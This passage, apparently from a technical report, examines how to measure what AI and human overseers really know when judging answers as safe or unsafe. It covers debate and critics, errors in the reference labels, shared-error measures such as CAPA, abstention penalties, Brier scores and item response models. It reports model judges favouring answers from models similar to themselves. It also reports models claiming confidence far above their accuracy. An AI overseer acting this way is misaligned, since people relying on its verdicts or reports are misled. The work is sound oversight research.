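Opus 4.5 had been rejecting too many right answers, and the critic made it accept more answers, both right and wrong. Anyone who looked only at the wrong answers would conclude that the critic had harmed it. Elasky and colleagues also compared full debates with a format in which only the proposer argued. In the first three pairings, debate reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 7.3 to 10.0 points and left rejection of right answers about the same.

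These judges were accepting or rejecting answers, so copying the critic could have raised their J, but copying the proposer could not. In the first three pairings, judges who saw the critic scored within three points of it. The researchers also replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger Qwen3.5-122B and scored both by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The larger judge did much better when only the proposer had argued (0.805 compared with 0.692), but after a debate the two scored almost the same (0.837 and 0.833). A judge's score with a critic present therefore shows little about how good the judge would be without one.

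In a sample of correct verdicts reached with a critic present, the judges in the first three pairings had worked through the problem themselves, rather than copying blindly, at least 91% of the time. For gpt-oss-20B, the rate was 31% after a debate and 16% after a critic's opening verdict. Confirming an objection takes some understanding, even if the judge would never have found it alone.

### Errors in the reference labels

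A team can prevent copying by collecting the overseer's label before showing the overseer any advice. But people and AI systems can make the same mistakes without seeing each other's answers. Berger and colleagues tested a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person settles any disagreement, also without seeing the AI's answer. The second person chose correctly 71% of the time when the AI was right but only 47% of the time when it was wrong, so the cases that misled the AI seem to have misled people too.

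Mistakes that the overseer shares with the reference labels distort its score. In a version of the running example with 100 unsafe and 100 safe answers, the overseer still flags 70% of the unsafe answers and 20% of the safe ones, so J is 0.50. Suppose the reference labels are wrong on ten answers in each class.

If those errors fall at random, the answers with an "unsafe" reference label are 90 unsafe ones and 10 safe ones. The overseer flags 63 of the 90 and 2 of the 10, so its measured hit rate is 0.65. By the same reasoning, its measured false-alarm rate is (18 + 7)/100 = 0.25. J falls to 0.40, although the overseer's labels haven't changed. Other patterns of error give very different results:

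| Where the 20 reference errors fall | Measured hit rate | Measured false-alarm rate | Measured J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| At random | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Only on answers the overseer labels correctly | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Only on answers the overseer labels wrongly | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

In the last row, the overseer and the reference make the same 20 errors, and the scorer counts all of them as correct. The same overseer can therefore score anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70 against a reference that is 90% accurate.

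Random errors in the reference lower J more when unsafe answers are rare. In the original example, with 40 unsafe and 160 safe answers, flipping 10% of the labels in each class would leave 52 answers labelled "unsafe", 16 of them actually safe. J would fall from 0.50 to 0.33, and even a perfect overseer would score only 0.67. If 2% of answers were unsafe, the same error rate would reduce the overseer's score to about 0.08, because most of the "unsafe" reference labels would be wrong. A team that knows the reference's error rates can correct for random errors, but the correction would be wrong if the overseer and the reference tend to make mistakes on the same items.

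### Measuring shared mistakes

Error consistency, which researchers developed to compare image classifiers with people, measures whether two raters fail on the same items more often than their accuracies would predict. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂ and their errors are independent, both are right or both are wrong on an expected share of

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

of the items. For two independent models that are each 90% accurate on binary items, this is the 82% calculated earlier. Error consistency then has the same form as kappa:

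(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

At 82% agreement it is 0, and if the two models make exactly the same errors, it is 1.

In the balanced example, the overseer is 75% accurate and the reference is 90% accurate, so their expected agreement is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70. When the reference's errors are random, they agree on 70% of the answers and error consistency is 0. In the last row of the table, they agree on 85%, so error consistency is (0.85 − 0.70)/(1 − 0.70) = 0.50. This is the maximum for this pair because the overseer makes 50 errors and the reference makes only 20, so at least 30 of the overseer's errors can't be shared.

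Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, extended error consistency to questions with more than two options. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probabilities that models assign to the options, so a model that barely prefers A and one that barely prefers B count as similar. Observed agreement is the chance that the two models would match if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. For questions with m options, expected agreement is

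a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1),

where a₁ and a₂ are now the average probabilities the models give to the right option. The division by m − 1 assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. With two options and no probabilities, CAPA is the same as error consistency.

CAPA measures shared error, not knowledge. If one overseer flips a coin on every binary item and another copies its answers, their CAPA is 1 even though neither knows anything. Two experts who are each 90% accurate and make independent errors have a CAPA of 0. Kappa for the same experts would be 0.64 on balanced items, because it counts their agreement on right answers as agreement beyond chance, while CAPA subtracts the agreement that their accuracies already explain.

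Goel and colleagues used CAPA to test whether model judges favour models that resemble them. They took 8,707 questions that work both with and without answer options, and calculated similarity from the multiple-choice version. Nine judges then decided whether 39 models' free-text answers were right, without seeing a reference answer. Judges accepted a larger share of answers from models more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84.

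Accuracy explains part of this correlation, since accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. Controlling for accuracy lowered the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for every judge.

The effect could be large. In one of their examples, the judge Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, whose multiple-choice accuracy was 41%, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, whose accuracy was 51%. If each model was about as accurate without the options as with them, the judge must have accepted at least half of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least a third of Llama's.

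The study can't show that similarity causes the favouritism. As Goel and colleagues acknowledge, that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable. Multiple-choice accuracy is also an imperfect control for the quality of free-text answers. Shared error is still a plausible explanation, because a judge that makes the same mistake as the model has no basis for rejecting the answer.

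If the reference is sound, an overseer that shares mistakes with the AI under review has a lower J because it accepts wrong answers. Sharing mistakes with the reference raises J, which may benefit a model overseer when a model also supplies the reference labels, as in *BabelSafe*. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Stronger overseers and stronger reference models may therefore share more errors.

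A team cannot find the errors an overseer shares with the reference just by comparing the two. Calculating error consistency requires the accuracy of both, and if the team treats the reference as perfect, the formula gives zero for every overseer. The team needs labels more trustworthy than the reference for at least a sample of the items.

Experts who check only the items on which the overseer and the reference disagree will miss the reference errors that the overseer shares. In the last row of the table, all 20 reference errors are among the 170 answers on which the two agree. Checking the 30 disagreements would find none of them, while a random sample of 50 agreements would contain about six.

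## Whether knowledge can be measured directly

Every correction so far starts from labels that a team has already collected. A team still designing its test can get more than a label by letting the overseer leave items blank, asking how sure the overseer is, testing the same fact twice or asking what is wrong with an answer. With enough overseers, it can also estimate each item's guessing rate.

### Letting the overseer leave items blank

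If the team announces formula scoring's penalty for wrong labels beforehand, an overseer with no idea of the right label can leave the item blank. Suppose a right label earns one point, a wrong label loses λ points and a blank earns nothing. If a label has probability q of being right, its expected score is q − λ(1 − q), so answering has a higher expected score than leaving a blank when q exceeds λ/(1 + λ).

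At the examiners' usual penalty of 1/(m − 1), this threshold is 1/m. A blind guess gains nothing on average, but any better guess gains something. Budescu and Bar-Hillel (1993) point out in *To Guess or Not to Guess* that people who want the highest expected score never do better by leaving a question blank. People therefore leave blanks partly because they are cautious or misjudge their chances.

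Suppose two overseers each know 40 of 100 binary items, have hunches about another 40 that are right 70% of the time, and have no idea about the last 20. Each right answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one. The bold overseer answers the first 80 and scores 40 + 28 − 12 = 56. The cautious one answers only what it knows and scores 40. Their scores differ by 16 points although they know the same things. Budescu and Bar-Hillel conclude that examiners should count only right answers, since people then have no reason to leave blanks.

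A higher penalty could remove the difference. At three points per wrong label, answering raises an overseer's expected score only if it is more than 75% confident, so both overseers should leave their hunches blank and score 40, the number of items they know for certain. But the difference disappears only if both follow this rule. If the bold overseer kept answering on hunches, its score would fall to 40 + 28 − 36 = 32.

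Language models often don't answer fewer questions when the penalty for a wrong answer rises. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) announced penalties from 0.1 to 100 points for wrong answers and found that models answered about as many questions at the highest penalties as at the lowest. On HLE, a very hard set of questions, all ten models had negative average scores at penalties of 10 or more, though they could have scored zero by never answering.

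Other models abstain often, but not because of the penalty. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models on short-answer questions and told them how confident they had to be before answering. With the required confidence at 75%, they abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. A team that counted these abstentions as gaps in knowledge would mostly have measured the effect of its prompt's wording.

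Larger models may do better. Moon cites a study in which they abstained more as the required confidence rose, although GPT-4o still abstained on 47% of questions when it needed only 10% confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), four models' stated confidence also helped predict when they would abstain. Abstentions therefore carry some information, even if models apply the announced threshold badly.

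It is less clear that abstaining improves the score. Under the usual penalty in *Check The Scoreboard*, GPT models rarely abstained, while Command-R+ abstained more than any other model on all three benchmarks. Models generally abstained more on graduate-level questions than on easier ones, so they could partly distinguish questions by difficulty.

The published scores for MMLU, which has four options per question, can be used to test the fixed-rate correction. For 27 of the 31 models, correcting their ordinary accuracy afterwards gives a score within about three points of the one they earned when they could abstain. GPT-5's scores are 0.917 and 0.920. Command-R+ and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did five or six points worse when they could abstain, as overly cautious students do. Two Llama models did better, but their ordinary accuracy also moved by 7 to 11 points when the researchers reworded the prompt.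 For most of these models, the researchers therefore learned little from announcing the penalty that they could not have learned from the old formula.

### Asking how sure the overseer is

A team can instead require the overseer to label every item and give the probability that each label is right. The overseer then needs a reason to report that probability honestly. A strictly proper scoring rule provides one, because only stating one's true beliefs gives the best expected score. *Experiential Learning and Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Bickel, 2009) describes examinations in which students assign a probability to every option.

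The Brier score is the best-known rule of this kind. If the overseer states a probability q that its label is right, it scores (1 − q)² when the label is right and q² when it is wrong, and lower scores are better. If its real belief is p, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest at q = p. Exaggeration and false modesty both make the expected score worse.

Two overseers who are each right on 75% of binary items have the same corrected score, 0.50, even if one knows half the answers and the other has only hunches. The Brier score separates them. The first overseer is certain of half the items, and right about them, and gives 50% on the rest, so its Brier score is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125. The second gives 75% on every item and scores 0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875.

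If the knowledge-or-guess model is true and the overseer reports its confidence honestly, the Brier score is (1 − k)/4, so k = 1 − 4 × Brier. This formula gives 0.50 for the overseer who knows half the items. But it gives 0.25 for the overseer with hunches, who knows none of the items for certain, so the result is still not simply the share of items known.

An overseer's confidence also helps to identify misconceptions. An overseer with a false belief is confident in a wrong label, while one who is guessing should report about 50% confidence. If 20 of the 44 errors in the running example came from false beliefs, the team should see about 20 confident errors and 24 hesitant ones.

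A weakness of the Brier score is that it reflects how well overseers judge their own reliability as well as how much they know about the answers. An overseer who is right on 75% of the items but claims certainty on all of them scores 0.25, the same as one who knows nothing and says 50% throughout. The score also depends on how common safe answers are. In the running example, someone who never reads the answers but reports an 80% chance that each is safe would score 0.16, better than the 0.1875 of the overseer with hunches. A team should therefore compare Brier scores with 0.16 on that set, and with 0.25 only when safe and unsafe answers are equally common.

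People's confidence seems to give some indication of whether they are right. Carro and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after reading a debate. Of the pooled judgments, 61.3% were right. Judgments with a rating of at least 85 made up 27.6% of the total, and 75.0% of them were right. It follows that about 56% of the remaining judgments were right, which is not far above chance.

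But even the most confident people were wrong a quarter of the time, so a high rating did not mean they knew the answer. People rated their confidence from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" instead of giving a probability, so their ratings can't be used to calculate a Brier score. A team that wants one has to ask people how likely they are to be right and explain that 50% means they are guessing.

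Models' stated confidence can be much less realistic. On HLE, Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini's confidence averaged 91% and differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points. A team can recalibrate such numbers, for example by treating "90%" as 60% if only 60% of the answers given with that confidence are correct, but the adjustment may not transfer to other questions. Moon calibrated models' self-assessments on one set of trivia questions and used them to decide which questions to answer in another. At a 75% threshold, this worked worse than letting the models decide for themselves when to abstain.

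Asking a model for probabilities can also test whether it follows the format. In *Check The Scoreboard*, Llama 3.1 70B was right on 88.5% of grade-school science questions but scored zero when it had to spread probabilities over the options. A simpler scheme in the same study offered three levels of confidence. From lowest to highest, they added one, two or three points for a right answer and subtracted zero, two or six for a wrong one. The middle level gives the best expected score when confidence is between 67% and 80%, and the highest level does above 80%. Human overseers may find three levels easier to use than exact probabilities.

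### Testing the same fact twice

Knowledge should survive a change in the question, while luck often won't. Suppose an overseer knows half of a set of facts and faces two binary items on each. If it makes a fresh guess every time, it gets both items right on

k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.50 + 0.125 = 62.5%

of the facts, compared with 75% for a single item. The overseer with 75% hunches about everything would get both right on only 56%, provided its hunches about the two items are independent.

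Two versions also allow the team to drop the assumption that guesses succeed half the time. If the versions are equally hard and the overseer guesses equally well on everything it doesn't know, then

1 − k = (share wrong on one version)² / (share wrong on both versions).

For the overseer who knows half the facts, this gives 0.25²/0.125 = 0.50. For the overseer with hunches, it gives 0.25²/0.0625 = 1, so k is zero, as it should be. But the team needs a large sample, because with 200 pairs the difference between 62.5% and 56% is less than two standard errors.

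The inference fails if the overseer remembers its first guess and repeats it. It will then be right on both versions 75% of the time and wrong on both 25% of the time, and the formula will give a k of 0.75. The formula would also overestimate k for the biased model judges that agreed with themselves almost perfectly. False beliefs cause repeated errors too. For an overseer who knows 30% of the facts, is misinformed about 20% and guesses the rest, the formula would give a k of 0.38. With a third version of each item, the team could estimate the share of false beliefs and the guessing rate together.

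For safety labels, the second version of an answer should have the opposite correct label. A team could pair an answer that recommends a safe dose with one that differs only in recommending a lethal dose. An overseer who labels everything "safe" would never get both labels in a pair right. One who knows half the facts and flags a share g of the answers it is unsure about would get both labels right in 0.50 + 0.50 × g(1 − g) of the pairs. This is between 0.605 and 0.625 for any g from 0.3 to 0.7, so readiness to flag has almost no effect in that range.

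Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation*, made 26 versions of each of 1,273 five-option medical questions. Some shuffled the options, some replaced a wrong option with "none of the above", and some offered only the right answer and one wrong one. The table compares each model's accuracy on the original questions with the share of questions it got right in every version.

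| Model | Accuracy | After fixed-rate correction | Right in every version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.11 |

If the models either knew an answer or guessed blindly, the last two columns would be nearly equal. MedLlama3's scores in those columns are 50 points apart, so most of its apparent knowledge depended on how the options were laid out. Ranked by accuracy alone, it would have placed slightly above BioMedical Llama3.

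Cavalin and colleagues treat the last column as a stand-in for real knowledge, but it is a strict test. A model that answered each version correctly 98% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 26 right on only 59% of questions. The test can also be too lenient, because a model that remembered the right answer from its training data could recognise it in every version.

The recommended score multiplies accuracy by one minus the gap between accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every version. Oddly, this gives a blind guesser a score well above zero. A guesser with an accuracy of 0.20 would almost never be right in every version, so its score would be about 0.20 × 0.80 = 0.16. A team that wants to estimate knowledge would do better to report accuracy and the share correct in every version side by side.

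### Estimating a guessing floor from many overseers

Large testing programmes often use item response models, which relate the chance of a right answer to the ability of the person and the properties of the item. One of them, the three-parameter model, includes guessing. *Optimal item calibration in the context of the Swedish Scholastic Aptitude Test* (2024) gives its usual form:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

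The person's ability is θ, and the other three quantities belong to the item:

- The difficulty, b, is the ability at which the chance of a right answer is halfway between c and 1.
- The discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point.
- The guessing floor, c, is the chance that remains for somebody with extremely low ability.

With c = 0.5 and a = 1, a person whose ability equals the difficulty is right 75% of the time. Someone two units more able is right 94% of the time, and someone two units less able is right 56% of the time. If we treat the fraction without c as k, the chance of knowing the answer, the formula becomes k + (1 − k)c. This is the knowledge-or-guess model again, except that k now depends on the person and the item, and we estimate the guessing rate from the data.

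That rate can be far from 1/m. In *An item response theory evaluation of the Light and Spectroscopy Concept Inventory* (2017), it ranged from near zero to about 40% across the items of one test. A tempting wrong option can reduce it to zero, as *Analyzing Force Concept Inventory with Item Response Theory* (2010) suggests for one physics question.

Estimating the floor takes many weak respondents. Able people get an item right whatever its floor is, so their answers provide almost no information about it. *Sequential Estimation in Item Calibration with A Two-Stage Design* (2012) therefore recommends using people with low ability. If ability follows a bell curve, only about 23 of 1,000 respondents are more than two standard deviations below average. An estimate from those 23 would have a margin of error of about ±0.18 around a floor of 0.25. The floor is even harder to estimate for easy items,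 because even weak respondents know many of the answers. A pool of weak overseers therefore suits this model better than a class of good students.

A single overseer's labels cannot identify the floor, because a high score could come from ability or from easy guessing. In the running example, the overseer's accuracy of 0.78 fits a floor of 0.20 with 73% of the items known, a floor of 0.50 with 56% known, or a floor of 0.70 with 27% known. More labels from the same overseer would measure the 0.78 more precisely but would not help to choose between these explanations.

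If most overseers label items "safe" when unsure, the estimated floor will be high for items whose correct answer is "safe" and low for those whose correct answer is "unsafe". The floor will then depend on how readily overseers flag items, which varies between overseers, but the model gives everyone the same floor on a given item. *Robust Estimation of Item Parameters via Divergence Measures in Item Response Theory* (2025) notes that researchers have questioned the assumption of a shared floor. *Bayesian Item Response Modeling in R with brms and Stan* (2019) suggests designing items whose guessing probability is known in advance, which the team could do by shuffling options or using balanced pairs.

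Item response models are more useful for comparing overseers who label different items. In simulations without guessing, *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) gave people only the 12 easy items from a set of 25. The share they got right differed from their expected score on the full set by 0.24 on average, while an item response model's estimate differed by 0.10. But these models estimate people's ability relative to others, not the share of items they know. When the rest of the population became much more able, the same people's estimates moved by 71% of the spread in scores, although neither they nor the items had changed.

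### Asking what is wrong with the answer

The team can also ask the overseer what is wrong with each answer it flags. In the running example, 28 of the flags were correct. If the overseer knew half of the answers in each class, it recognised 20 of the dangers and flagged the other 8 by luck. If it has to pick each fault from a list of five, it should pick correctly in the 20 cases it recognised and in one or two of the 8 lucky ones, or about 22 in all. If R is the number of faults it picks correctly among the 28, the team can estimate the number of dangers it recognised as (5R − 28)/4, which is 20.5 for R = 22.

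Asking for reasons still leaves a correction for guessing, but a much smaller one. The team has to remove 8 lucky flags using the false-alarm rate when it has no reasons to check, but only one or two lucky cases remain when it does. An open question would leave fewer still, because there is no list from which to pick the right fault. Chen and colleagues checked their model judges' rejections this way.

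An overseer's reasons can also help identify errors in the reference labels. Each of the 32 false alarms may be a mistake by the overseer or a danger that the reference missed, and an expert can use a specific objection to decide what to check. By contrast, *Check The Scoreboard* asked every model to explain its choice but scored only the choice.

The method works poorly for "safe" labels, since a safe answer has no fault to name. The team could ask what the overseer checked, but a plausible list of checks doesn't prove that the overseer made them. An experienced nurse may sense correctly that a prescription is wrong without being able to explain why, so counting only judgements backed by good reasons can underestimate what she knows. An overseer that copies a label from another model can also copy the explanation.

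### What each method would cost a labelling team

For the 200 answers in the running example, the methods would require roughly the following work:

| Method | Extra work for the overseer | Extra work for the team |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks with a penalty | None | Explain the penalty and check that overseers respond to it |
| Stated confidence | 200 probabilities | Teach the scale and check calibration |
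| Matched pairs | 200 more labels | Write 200 more answers with reliable reference labels |
| Item response model | None | Recruit hundreds of overseers for the same items |
| Reasons | 60 short explanations | Have an expert read them |

Measuring knowledge directly is more practical when the overseer is a model, because extra labels take little effort to collect. In *Check The Scoreboard*, the median MMLU answer took 186 tokens (the word fragments that models produce) under plain scoring, 197 when the model could abstain and 276 when it gave a probability for every option. Cavalin and colleagues' 26 versions of each question multiply the number of queries by 26, but a program can generate them because the right answer stays the same. Creating safety pairs with opposite labels requires a person who understands the subject.

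For human overseers, expert time is probably the main constraint, which favours collecting confidence ratings on every item and reasons for the flags. If the team wants only to count detected dangers, the expert needs to read only the 28 reasons given for correct flags. Matched pairs are worth writing for a smaller sample. For an overseer who knows half the facts, fifty pairs would estimate k to within about 0.18, almost as precisely as 100 unrelated binary items would. The overseer's preference for saying "safe" would hardly affect the result.
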